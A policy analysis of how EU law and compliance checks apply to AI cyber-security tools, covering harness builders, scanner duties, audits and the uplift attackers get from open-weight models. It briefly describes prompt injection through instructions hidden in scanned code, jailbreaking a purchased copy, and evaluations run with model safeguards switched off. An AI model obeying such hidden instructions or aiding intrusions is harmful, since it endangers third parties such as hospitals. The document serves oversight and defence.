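The Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models are more relevant. They apply to models with "systemic risk", which includes foreseeable harm to public security that can spread through the value chain. The developer of such a model must test it, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers of general-purpose models must also document the models' abilities and limits for companies that build on them.

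These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, and restrict the model's availability if necessary. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus also expanded the office's enforcement role. The Commission therefore has statutory power to impose a restriction like the one the US government imposed on Anthropic in June through export law.

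Under Commission guidance from July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than roughly one-third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, that is about 10²⁵. Building a harness can make a model more useful to attackers, but it uses no training compute and so never reaches the threshold. Retraining an open-weight model to stop refusing cyber requests also makes it more useful to attackers, and probably takes far too little compute to reach the threshold.

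### Does the harness builder have a legal role?

Riegler and colleagues argue that a harness builder fits none of the Act's roles cleanly. A harness can supply most of a system's capability, as it did in their experiment, so they want the duty to assess the system to fall on whoever controls the system and can foresee what it will do. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) also finds that AI supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's fixed roles.

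The Act already covers anyone who puts an AI system into service, which it defines as supplying a system for first use directly to a deployer "or for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A security contractor that builds a harness around a model and uses it on the bank's network meets that definition. Riegler and colleagues argue that the rule may not apply because a harness built to evaluate a model often stays inside one organisation and never reaches a market, but the definition includes own use. A lawyer could still argue that an unnamed internal tool isn't in service "under its own name or trademark", though that would be a narrow exception.

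Their second reply is that the rule on substantial modification applies only to high-risk systems already on the market, whereas the harness builder usually starts with a general-purpose model. This is true, but a company that combines a model with tools, memory and instructions has developed a new AI system, so it is a provider from the start and doesn't need to become one by modifying someone else's system. The Act calls a provider that integrates a model into a system a "downstream provider". *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) also treats integrators as a separate group from model providers, fine-tuners and deployers.

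Riegler and colleagues are much more convincing on the duties the Act imposes than on the titles it assigns. The general-purpose rules bind the model's developer, while the rules for downstream providers are light and mostly concern information. None of these rules requires the builder of an ordinary, low-risk system to find out what attacks the system can carry out. The harness builder therefore usually has a role in the Act but no duty relevant to offensive misuse.

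The Act is harder to apply to people who publish a harness without a model. It defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate outputs from its input, and a set of scripts and prompts cannot do that until somebody connects a model. Article 25 also exempts free, open-source tools from its requirement that suppliers of high-risk systems agree in writing to share information. Attackers use public harnesses, but making publishers legally responsible would also discourage honest researchers, who share the same tools so that others can check their results.

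The duty that Riegler and colleagues propose would bind evaluators, integrators, red teams and procurement testers, and is meant to make capability figures accurate. They accept that attackers would ignore it. It could still prevent a bad approval. For example, a developer might license a modest model to a security company because the model alone writes poor exploits, without knowing that the company's harness makes them work. A legislature could require anyone who sells such a system, or uses one professionally, to test it as assembled and give the developer the results. The legislature would have to specify when a new version needs another test, since builders may change a harness every week.

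Developers would still have duties under this proposal. They would publish test results as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, and describe the prompts, tools and budget used. They would monitor use where they still could, and test open-weight models especially thoroughly before release. Riegler and colleagues concede that their argument also supports restricting access, because a developer that cannot predict what others will be able to do with a model has good reason to limit who can use it.

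### Checking components under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security requirements for products that contain software and connect to a device or network. Riegler and colleagues cite its Article 13(5) as a precedent for holding a product's assembler responsible. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence over third-party components, including free, open-source ones, so that they do not compromise the product's cybersecurity. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that a company that assembles components into a new product counts as its manufacturer, so a security company that sells an installable scanner is clearly a manufacturer under this law.

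The European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026 describes the check in two steps. The manufacturer works out what the product needs from the component, then verifies that the component provides it, using the supplier's documents and, where appropriate, its own tests. For example, a scanner needs a model that ignores instructions hidden in the code it reads. The security company could plant 500 such instructions in sample programs and count how many the model follows. If the model follows too many, the company can restrict what the scanner does with the model's output.

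Whether the model counts as part of the product depends partly on where it runs. An open-weight model shipped inside the scanner is a component. A restricted model usually stays on the developer's servers, and under the draft guidance, remote software belongs to the product only if the manufacturer developed it or had it made to order. A licensed service sold to many customers does not qualify, but the security company must still consider the risk. *The new CRA guidance in practice*, an account of the final guidance by the consultancy SCHUTZWERK, explains that a manufacturer must assess another company's generic storage service like any component, with diligence proportionate to the risk. The same reasoning should apply to a licensed model.

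Article 13(5) has a serious weakness as a precedent for regulating offensive misuse, because it protects the product and the people who rely on it. A scanner that writes effective exploits for criminals could pass every check if the scanner itself is secure. The CRA does require products to minimise their effect on the availability of other networks' services, but that would apply if a scanner flooded a stranger's server, not if it quietly copied the stranger's files. Riegler and colleagues are right that the CRA makes the assembler responsible, but a legislature would still have to add a duty to assess harm to outsiders.

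The reporting rules have the same limit. Most of the CRA applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026). A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send details within 72 hours and file a final report later. It must also inform affected users. The time limits run from when the manufacturer becomes aware, which means when an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty (cyberresilienceact.eu). The EU's reporting platform doesn't yet record that moment for exploited vulnerabilities, so the manufacturer needs its own records to show that it reported on time.

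| What happens | Must the scanner's manufacturer report it under the CRA? |
|---|---|
| An outsider hides instructions in code, and the scanner runs malware on the bank's network | Yes, if the manufacturer learns of it |
| A criminal buys the scanner and jailbreaks their own copy | Probably not, because the criminal owns the system and has permitted the attack on it |
| A bank employee uses the scanner, working as designed, to break into a hospital | Probably not, because the product has no flaw and the hospital is not its user |

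In the last two cases, the product helps an attacker against somebody else. The CRA lets anyone report cyber threats voluntarily, but a company has little reason to disclose that its scanner helped someone steal from a hospital. A duty to report known attacks on third parties, like the one in the specimen purchasing clause, would cover both cases.

### Who owes what for a flaw scanner?

Suppose a European security company sells the bank a scanner that the bank installs on its own machines. With the developer's approval, the scanner sends code to a restricted model on the developer's servers. The model is powerful enough to carry systemic risk. The table shows the main duties.

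| Who owes it | To whom | What they owe | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | EU AI Office | Testing, reduction of systemic risks, answers to requests | AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Developer | Security company | Documentation of the model's abilities and limits | AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Security company | Developer | Use only in the approved product, protection of keys, notice of misuse | Access contract |
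| Security company | Bank | A secure product, checked components and repairs | CRA, from December 2027 |
| Security company | Authorities and affected users | Notice of exploited flaws and severe incidents | CRA, since September 2026 |
| Security company | Maker of a faulty component | Notice of the flaw and any repair it has written | CRA, from December 2027 |
| Bank | Security company | Proof that it may test each target; supervision of its users | Only the sales contract, if it says so |
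| Nobody | Hospitals and other possible victims | An assessment of attacks the finished scanner could carry out | None |

The bank employee who attacks the hospital commits a crime, but the companies have few legal duties to prevent it. The scanner isn't high-risk, so the bank has no relevant duty as a deployer under the AI Act. The security company must tell the developer what it knows if their contract requires it. If the attack caused a death or seriously disrupted the hospital, the developer might have to report a serious incident to the AI Office, but only if it learned of the attack.

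Operating duties could fill much of this gap if each went to the company best able to carry it out. The security company can build the ownership check and the connection limits into the scanner once, for every customer. Only the bank knows which employee had which assignment that night, so it should approve the targets and compare the logs with the assignments. The developer can see patterns across many customers, but shouldn't have to judge whether one employee had permission to test one server. The developer has no direct agreement with the bank, so the access contract could require the security company to include the bank's duties in its sales contract.

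The division changes if the company offers the scanner only through a website. Orrick explains that the CRA usually doesn't cover software that people use remotely without installing. Cloud services instead fall under NIS 2, an EU directive on the security of organisations and their networks. The rules that apply therefore depend on whether the bank downloads the scanner. A duty aimed at offensive misuse should not depend on this, because the scanner has the same model and the same ability to attack a hospital either way.

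A product built on a restricted model may also outlast its access to that model. The CRA requires manufacturers to deal with a product's vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less. The developer or a government could cut off the model much sooner, as happened in June, so the security company can't promise that it will be available for that long. The company can design the scanner to stop safely when the model becomes unavailable, which is how the draft guidance expects manufacturers to handle the loss of a remote service. If the company switches to a model that also exploits the flaws it finds, the scanner's purpose may have changed enough to make it a new product, which needs a new assessment under the CRA.

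Small companies will find these duties hard to meet. The CRA exempts small enterprises from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but not from the duty to report. An eight-person contractor can set up short-lived keys and a firewall in a few days, but having a second person approve every exploit could take up much of another tester's time. A sensible rule would require every organisation to set these technical limits, and require a second approval only for exploits against live systems whose failure could hurt people.

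## How could a government check that buyers and deployers comply?

Suppose a law required the bank's security contractor to run background checks on its testers, replace its keys every day and attack only systems named in a written authorisation. The contractor could break all of these rules without anyone outside the firm noticing, so the law would achieve little unless the government could check compliance. The table ranks six methods of checking by how hard they are for a dishonest customer to evade, starting with the easiest.

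| Method | What it proves | How it can fail | Cost | Who sees the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | That someone signed a statement, which a prosecutor may use later | The signer lies, guesses or doesn't know | Staff time | Nobody outside the organisation |
| Documents checked against public registries | That a company or credential exists | It belongs to someone else, or the company is only a shell | Minutes per document | The checker, who sees mostly public facts |
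| Identity and business verification | That a real person applied for a real company | The person is a front for somebody else | Low per applicant | The verification company, which may keep identity documents |
| Third-party assessment | That security measures existed when the assessor looked | The customer tidies up for the visit, or the assessor is lenient | Tens of thousands of dollars | The assessor, who sees internal systems and interviews staff |
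| Inspection of logs | What the customer's accounts did | The customer edits the logs or uses another account or model | Continuing work by people or software | Whoever reads the logs, which may describe clients' unrepaired flaws |
| Undercover applications | How often the checks themselves fail | The checkers learn to recognise the tests | Months of preparation | The testers, who see no real customer's data |

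A stronger method doesn't always replace a weaker one, because they check different things. An assessor can confirm that the contractor screens its staff, but only the logs show which server a tester attacked.

### Signed statements

The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, has relied on attestation for years. About 200,000 companies supply it, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Since 2017, those that hold sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet the 110 requirements in security standards from NIST, the US standards agency. For the next eight years, the government relied largely on the companies' own reports of their compliance, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*.

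Audits contradicted those reports. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) describes a 2019 audit that found nine contractors were not meeting many of the requirements, including some of the most basic. In 2022 the department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation. If half of all such contractors had complied, a random sample of ten would have had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including no compliant company. The auditors may not have chosen at random, but in a survey of 300 suppliers that year, 70% claimed to comply and only 13% met the minimum. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2022) warned that such problems could remain undetected without a framework for assessing existing contractors.

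An organisation can misstate its compliance without meaning to lie. The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits assessors for the Pentagon, admits that its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the outside assessments that followed. It says that when IT staff report a gap, their bosses may take it as a sign of poor performance. The Cyber AB has an interest in promoting outside assessment, but its explanation of how honest employees come to overstate their employer's security is plausible. Infosecurity Magazine reports that contractors have admitted their rising self-reported scores may not be accurate (*US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*).

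The government also tried attestation for the software it buys. In 2020 Russian spies broke into federal agencies through an update to SolarWinds software, and the Biden administration later told agencies to collect a signed form from their software suppliers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the final form in March 2024. The supplier's chief executive or an authorised employee signed it to state that the company followed certain secure development practices. In January 2025 President Biden ordered a stronger version, in which suppliers would send supporting evidence and CISA would check a sample. President Trump cancelled that plan in June 2025. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement, calling it burdensome and unproven, and let each agency decide whether to use the form. The government had not begun to check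 the statements systematically, so the policy provides little evidence about whether suppliers told the truth.

The threat of punishment can make a signed statement of compliance more reliable. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. Reckless disregard for the truth counts as knowledge. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, which gives employees a reason to report what an auditor might miss.

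In 2021, for example, the defence contractor MORSECORP reported a security score of 104, on a scale from −203 to 110. The following year a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. It did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million, and a whistleblower received $851,000. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* suggests that inaccurate statements may now carry more legal risk, because self-assessment is once again the main check.

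The False Claims Act has not made attestation reliable by itself, since contractors misreported their security while it was in force. It would also leave out many AI customers. If the bank's contractor lied to Anthropic about background checks to get Red Team Access, Anthropic could withdraw the contractor's access or sue for breach of contract, but the Act would not apply because the contractor would not be claiming federal money. Lying to a federal agency can be a crime even when no money is involved, so a government that wants penalties could require customers to file their statements with an agency as well as with the developer.

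### Registries and identity checks

Anthropic asks applicants for evidence that it can check independently, such as a link to a public registry, a certification directory or the issuer's page. It says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, and that the name on the evidence should match the applicant's. This check catches forged certificates because the issuer has no record of them, but someone else's genuine certificate may pass unless the checker links it to the applicant. An identity document and a live selfie help to do this, but an accomplice with a clean record and a real passport can supply both.

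Applicants can prove some facts by demonstrating them. For example, customers who use Claude through a cloud provider run a command in their cloud account to show Anthropic that they administer it. This kind of check is easy to repeat and hard to fake without taking over the account. It can't verify anything that happens away from the computer, such as whether the firm interviewed a tester's former employer.

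When attackers are rare, even an accurate screen mostly flags honest people. In an invented example, 100,000 customers apply for access and 100 are malicious. A screen that catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate ones would flag 90 attackers and 1,998 honest customers.

| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| Admitted | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |
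| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 flagged applicants, about 4%, are malicious. If the government treated a flag as proof of malice, it would turn away about 22 honest defenders for every attacker it stopped.

A flag is more useful as a reason for closer review than for automatic rejection. At two hours each, reviewing 2,088 applications would take about 4,200 hours, or a year's work for two or three people. Suppose the reviewers correctly reject 90% of the malicious applicants they see and wrongly reject 5% of the legitimate ones. They would stop 81 malicious applicants and turn away about 100 legitimate ones. Compared with automatic rejection, nine more malicious applicants and about 1,900 more legitimate ones would get access. That is probably a good tradeoff for a model with modest capabilities, but perhaps not for one that could break into a power grid.

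These figures assume that each attacker applies once. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who applied seven times would have a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of getting in. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after a week. This is fair to an honest firm that forgot a document, but the screen must then detect rejected applicants who reapply under a new name.

### Outside assessment

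The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 because companies' self-reporting had been unreliable for years. CMMC kept the underlying security standards but changed how companies had to prove that they met them. The Pentagon simplified the program in 2024, and the Department of War's *About CMMC* describes the version now in force.

| Level | Who needs it | Requirements | Planned check | Check now |
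|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies with routine contract information | 15 | Self-assessment every year | The same |
| 2 | Companies with sensitive unclassified information | 110 | Outside assessment every three years if the information is defence-related, otherwise self-assessment | Self-assessment every three years |
| 3 | Companies with the most critical unclassified information | 134 | Government assessment every three years | Suspended |

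Companies must also affirm every year that they still comply. In an outside assessment at Level 2, the assessor reads policies and technical records, interviews employees and tests selected security measures. The first phase of CMMC, which used self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. Outside assessments were due to become a widespread condition of contracts a year later, but the department suspended them on 13 July 2026. For now it relies on self-assessments and selected inspections by its own staff. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that by late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's problems.

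The Department of War suspended the requirement because of its cost and a shortage of assessors, according to its *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026). The department had estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its initial assessment and affirmation, including roughly $31,000 paid to the assessors. The Small Business Administration estimates that the total cost can reach about $594,000. Much of the difference is the price of security measures that the companies were already supposed to have. CSIS points out that some critics confuse the cost of these measures with the cost of the assessment. An AI contractor that already had managed devices and short-lived keys would mainly pay for the assessment, but even $31,000 is a lot for an eight-person firm.

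Larger contractors made the burden worse by demanding Level 2 from subcontractors whose work did not yet involve sensitive information, in case it later did. With AI, a cautious bank might likewise demand the highest certificate from every supplier, including one that used a model only to sort security alerts.

The shortage of assessors was severe. About 80,000 contractors need Level 2 certification, according to ExecutiveGov, while The Cyber AB counted just over 1,100 certified assessors in August and about 2,000 certifications since early 2025. Assessing 80,000 companies every three years means about 26,700 assessments a year. With three assessors on each, every assessor would have to take part in about 73 a year, or one every five days. The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028. The department could have issued waivers in the meantime, but GAO warned that frequent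 waivers could defeat the programme's purpose of verifying security.

Outside assessments seem to find problems that companies miss. In a survey reported by MeriTalk, 63% of contractors that had undergone an assessment said they passed on the first attempt, though 97% had hired a managed services provider or advisory firm to help them prepare. If the answers are accurate, more than a third did not pass the first time, and some of those companies would presumably have signed a statement that they complied.

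A government also needs to check the assessors. Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026) describes the inspector general's review of 11 assessment organisations, each of which had to meet 12 conditions. Two were authorised without signing required agreements and codes of conduct, and four without confirmation that their quality-control leads had the right certifications. The auditors found good evidence for the other ten conditions. The gaps don't show that any assessor wrongly passed a contractor.

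An assessment also covers only the period when the assessor was looking. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants to replace "point-in-time assessments" with something more continuous. The Pentagon's review had received over 1,100 responses, more than half of which supported the pause. But the assessment organisations asked how the government would prove that contractors followed the rules without them, and Davies acknowledged that the Pentagon still had to resolve this.

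Schoemaker expects outside audits to be easier for AI, because an auditor would examine one product at a time. That approach has worked for FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services. It would suit tests of a seller's safeguards, but a customer's compliance depends on its staff, devices and authorisations. An assessor would have to examine the customer's whole organisation, as in CMMC, and far more organisations use AI than sell it.

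### Random audits

A government could audit a random sample of customers instead of assessing every one. If 2% of customers break the rules, 150 random audits have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of finding at least one of them. At $31,000 each, these audits would cost about $4.7 million, compared with $310 million for auditing all 10,000 customers of a hypothetical access programme.

The 95% figure holds only if auditors recognise every violation they examine. If they missed half, the chance of finding at least one would fall to 78%.

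Auditing a sample of customers can show whether rule-breaking is widespread, but it leaves most rule-breakers undetected. If 200 of a programme's 10,000 customers were breaking the rules and each customer had a 1.5% chance of an audit, the audits would find about three of them. If a firm saved $20,000 by skipping background checks, the penalty would have to exceed $1.3 million for cheating to lose money on average. Rewards for whistleblowers would raise the chance of getting caught without more audits.

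Random audits are also much better at finding common carelessness than rare attackers. If only 0.1% of customers were malicious, as in the screening example, 150 audits would have a 14% chance of including at least one. The government would need about 3,000 audits for a 95% chance. It should therefore use random audits to measure how well customers follow the rules, and use reports of misuse and suspicious activity to choose which other customers to investigate.

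### Inspecting logs without exposing secrets

An auditor could check the bank's contractor by picking 50 jobs at random, reading the authorisation for each and comparing it with the addresses that the AI agent contacted. This would reveal a tester who had used the firm's account to attack a hospital, but not one who had used a private account or a downloaded model, because that activity would not be in the firm's logs.

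The contractor could also delete the incriminating entries, but an auditor could check for this by comparing the log with the developer's bill. If the developer charged for 12,400 requests in a month and the contractor's log contained 12,150, the auditor would ask about the missing 250. For this check, the developer needs to keep only the number of requests, not their text.

The text is the difficult part, because anyone who steals it could learn about clients' unrepaired flaws. Stored text is also subject to court orders. In 2025 a US court in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve users' chats for several months, including deleted ones. The order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI stored none of their text. But if a thief uses one of these customers' keys, the developer can't go back and read what the thief did.

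| Arrangement | What a checker can learn | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps prompts and outputs | Everything the customer asked and received | Yes. Anthropic requires it of approved customers by default |
| Zero data retention | The number of requests, and anything automatic checks recorded at the time | Yes, for customers with an exemption |
| The customer stores the data in its own cloud | Whatever the customer must let the checker read | Anthropic has announced it but does not yet offer it generally |
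| Software summarises many conversations | Patterns of use, without a person reading each conversation | Yes. Anthropic described its system, Clio, in 2024 |
| The developer keeps only fingerprints of the text | Whether the customer later changed its log | The technique is common, but Anthropic's published requirements do not include it |
| Sealed hardware compares the log with the authorisations | Only the number of mismatches | The hardware exists, but this use is only a proposal |

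The rules differ between cloud providers. On one of Google's platforms, customers must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location before they can use their approved access. On Amazon Bedrock, the programme requires customer-controlled storage, which Anthropic has not yet made generally available. A bank that runs its software on Bedrock must therefore wait or use Claude some other way.

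Customer-controlled storage keeps the text away from the developer's employees and from anyone who breaks into the developer's systems, but it also leaves the evidence with the organisation under investigation. To reduce this problem, the developer could store a fingerprint, or hash, of each request while the contractor stores the request itself. A fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. Any change to the text produces a different code, and the code doesn't reveal the text if the text is long and unpredictable. An auditor who read 50 requests could confirm that the contractor had not altered them. The contractor could still claim to have lost its records, so the law would have to treat missing records as a violation.

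Sealed hardware could let an auditor learn even less about the client. Some processors can run a program on data that the machine's owner cannot read, and can prove which program they ran. The contractor could load its encrypted log, and the bank its encrypted list of authorised addresses. The program might report that 3 of 8,000 connections went to addresses not on the list, and the auditor would ask about only those three. This would work only if the contractor supplied a complete log, so the log would still need to be compared with the bill.

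Private screening already works for synthetic DNA. A free service called SecureDNA compares encrypted orders with a database of hazards without revealing the order to SecureDNA or the database to the supplier. This is possible because experts can list dangerous sequences in advance, which nobody can do for dual-use prompts. For AI, private comparison is therefore better for checking whether a target was on an approved list than for identifying malicious requests.

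### Undercover applicants

The 90% catch rate for malicious applicants in the screening example was an assumption. Nobody knows the real rate, because attackers who pass the checks don't reveal themselves. A government can estimate it by sending in fake applicants, much as the MIT researchers did when they ordered disguised virus fragments from DNA suppliers.

Congressional investigators have tested the licensing of radioactive material by applying as invented companies. In 2007 they obtained a licence within 28 days from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which relied on the company's documents. They then altered the licence so that it appeared to permit unlimited purchases. They had also applied to the state of Maryland, but withdrew when officials there said they would visit the site. In a second test, published in 2016, one of three invented companies got a licence from an official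 who accepted its promises to put security measures in place later.

To test how an AI developer screens applicants, a government could create 50 fake testing firms with different weaknesses, such as borrowed certificates or invented clients. If the developer approved five of them, the best estimate of its failure rate would be 10%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. The government should also submit applications that deserve approval, because otherwise a developer could get a perfect result by rejecting everyone. Preparation would be slow, because Anthropic's registration rule for small testing firms means the fake firms would have to exist for at least a year before applying.

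These tests need a clear legal basis, because applicants normally promise that their information is true. Developers' senior managers could agree to the tests in general without learning the names or dates. Testers who are approved should not use the model on any real target. The government should give the developer the detailed results but publish only the failure rate, because revealing which documents worked would help real attackers.

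### Who should do the checking?

The Cyber AB argues that the Pentagon can check compliance in only three ways: self-assessment, government inspection or third-party certification. It considers self-assessment a proven failure and government inspection impractical at the scale needed. For AI, developers and cloud providers could also do the checking, because they handle every request to the models they run and can observe some of what customers do.

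A developer can spot a stolen key within minutes and switch it off. But it doesn't know which targets the bank has authorised, and it earns money from the customers it would be policing. A developer that checked customers more thoroughly than its rivals might lose business. Publishing the results of undercover tests would counter that pressure by making lax developers look bad. Cloud providers can see who pays for an account and where its requests come from, even when a customer rents servers to run an open-weight model. But they too would earn money from the customers they checked, and some sell their own models.

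Accredited assessors can visit an office and interview its staff, which neither developers nor cloud providers normally do. The assessors' main weakness is that the company they assess usually chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied the same problem among pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). In their experiment, some factories had auditors who were randomly assigned and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors sometimes rechecked the auditors' work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI assessments could use the same arrangement, which would also spare small contractors the assessor's fee if taxpayers or developers paid into the fund.

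Only the state can compel a company to hand over records and impose penalties. It can also oversee outside assessors. In the defence programme, the Defense Contract Management Agency says one of its centres is the only body authorised to assess them. But a government that reads contractors' logs learns about flaws in other people's systems, and its intelligence agencies may want to use those flaws. Foreign clients would have good reason to worry about this. The auditing body should therefore be separate from those agencies and legally barred from disclosing unrepaired flaws to anyone except the people who can repair them.

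A government could divide the checking according to what each party can see. Developers and cloud providers would run the automatic checks on keys, login methods and unusual activity. Assessors would visit only the customers with the most dangerous access, and every developer would accept their findings, so the bank's contractor would not have to pass the same inspection separately for each developer. The government would audit a random sample, run the undercover tests and punish false statements.

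Schoemaker recommends leaving final approval to the government, partly because of an earlier objection to CMMC by Frank Kendall, who later became Secretary of the Air Force. Kendall had argued that private assessors were taking over the government's job of deciding who could bid for contracts. That reasoning is sound when the government is the buyer. But if the government had final approval when a private company sells a model to a private bank, the bank would in effect need a licence to buy AI, which would raise the problems of authority and fairness that arose in June. In private sales, the government would do better to publish the standard and hear appeals from customers who believe that a developer or assessor applied it wrongly.

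## Which requirements would reduce attackers' uplift most?

Even if every buyer and deployer complied, attackers could switch to other models. Requirements that keep attackers away from one model therefore become less useful as the alternatives improve. Making targets harder to attack is a more durable requirement because it works whichever model the attacker uses.

### When blocked attackers switch

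In an example with invented numbers, 100 attackers use AI. Fifty have ordinary accounts with a developer, 20 use stolen access, and 30 run open-weight models. Compared with having no AI, each attacker gets 1 unit of uplift from a hosted model or 0.6 units from an open-weight model. The total is 50 + 20 + (30 × 0.6) = 88 units. A new identity check then blocks 40 of the 50 account holders. Thirty of them switch to open-weight models and 10 give up. The table shows the result, and what would happen if open-weight models gave 0.9 units.

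| Route | Attackers before | Attackers after | Uplift at 0.6, before → after | Uplift at 0.9, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts | 50 | 10 | 50 → 10 | 50 → 10 |
| Stolen access | 20 | 20 | 20 → 20 | 20 → 20 |
| Open-weight models | 30 | 60 | 18 → 36 | 27 → 54 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 88 → 66 | 97 → 84 |

The check blocks 80% of the account holders but reduces total uplift by only 25%. With the better open-weight models, the reduction is about 13%.

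The 10 attackers who give up account for 10 units of the reduction in both cases. The 30 who switch lose 0.4 units each in the first case, for a total of 12, but only 0.1 each in the second, for a total of 3. As open-weight models improve, a larger share of an access rule's effect comes from people who give up when they meet an obstacle, and these are more likely to be beginners than professional criminals.

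Some of those who switch would probably choose stolen access, which resellers have offered for about $60 a month. If 15 of the 30 did so, they would keep their full unit of uplift, and the total would fall by only 18%, to 72. An identity check therefore works better alongside a duty to protect keys. The calculation also leaves out a drawback of the check, which is that a developer can ban attackers on its own service and warn their victims but can't see the 30 who now run a model on their own machines.

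### How far behind are open-weight models?

The newest tests support values both above 0.9 and far below 0.6, depending on the target. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares Moonshot's latest open-weight model with the model that the US government suspended in June. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small corporate network called "Doing Life" in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. These differences are too small to show that Kimi is better. Each successful attack cost only about $42, and AISI did not have to jailbreak or modify Kimi because it refused no requests.

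Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few selected partners in June. About five months later, in November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone could download a model that matched Mythos 5 on these ranges.

Neither model completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. The table compares these results with July's figures from UK AISI and CAISI for Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

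| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model | Open-weight result divided by closed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, completed attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10 | Mythos 5: 2 of 10 | About 1, given so few attempts |
| Zero Energy, completed attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro: none | GPT-6 Astra: every completed run | 0 |
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | Kimi K3: 17 | Leading US models: 28.5 | 0.6 |
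| The Last Ones, completed attacks | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 | Best US model: 7 of 10 | 0.14 |
| ExploitBench, exploits that run the attacker's own code | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Leading US models: 20 of 41 on average | 0 |

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into exploits. The third and fourth rows describe the same runs, but one gives 0.6 and the other 0.14 because a model can get more than halfway through an attack without being able to finish it. The better measure depends on the attacker. A thief who needs the protected database gains nothing from a model that completes only 17 steps, unless a human can take over from there.

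The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. A real attacker with an ordinary account would face those safeguards, while Kimi's safeguards barely interfere. An attacker who can't find a jailbreak may therefore get more help from Kimi, an open-weight model, than from the hosted American models.

Other estimates express the gap in time. AISI finds that the gap of four to seven months it measured in July has broadly held. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many cyber tests. The best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That put it between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few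 tests. AISI's December result suggests that the gap has stopped narrowing for now, although *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, calls it "real but narrowing".

At the current rate of progress, a lead of a few months gives a model a substantial advantage. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months ahead can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long (2^(4/4.7)), and one seven months ahead can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, so the advantage may be larger.

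The open-weight models are cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker who sends the same simple attack to thousands of companies could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

### What harnesses add

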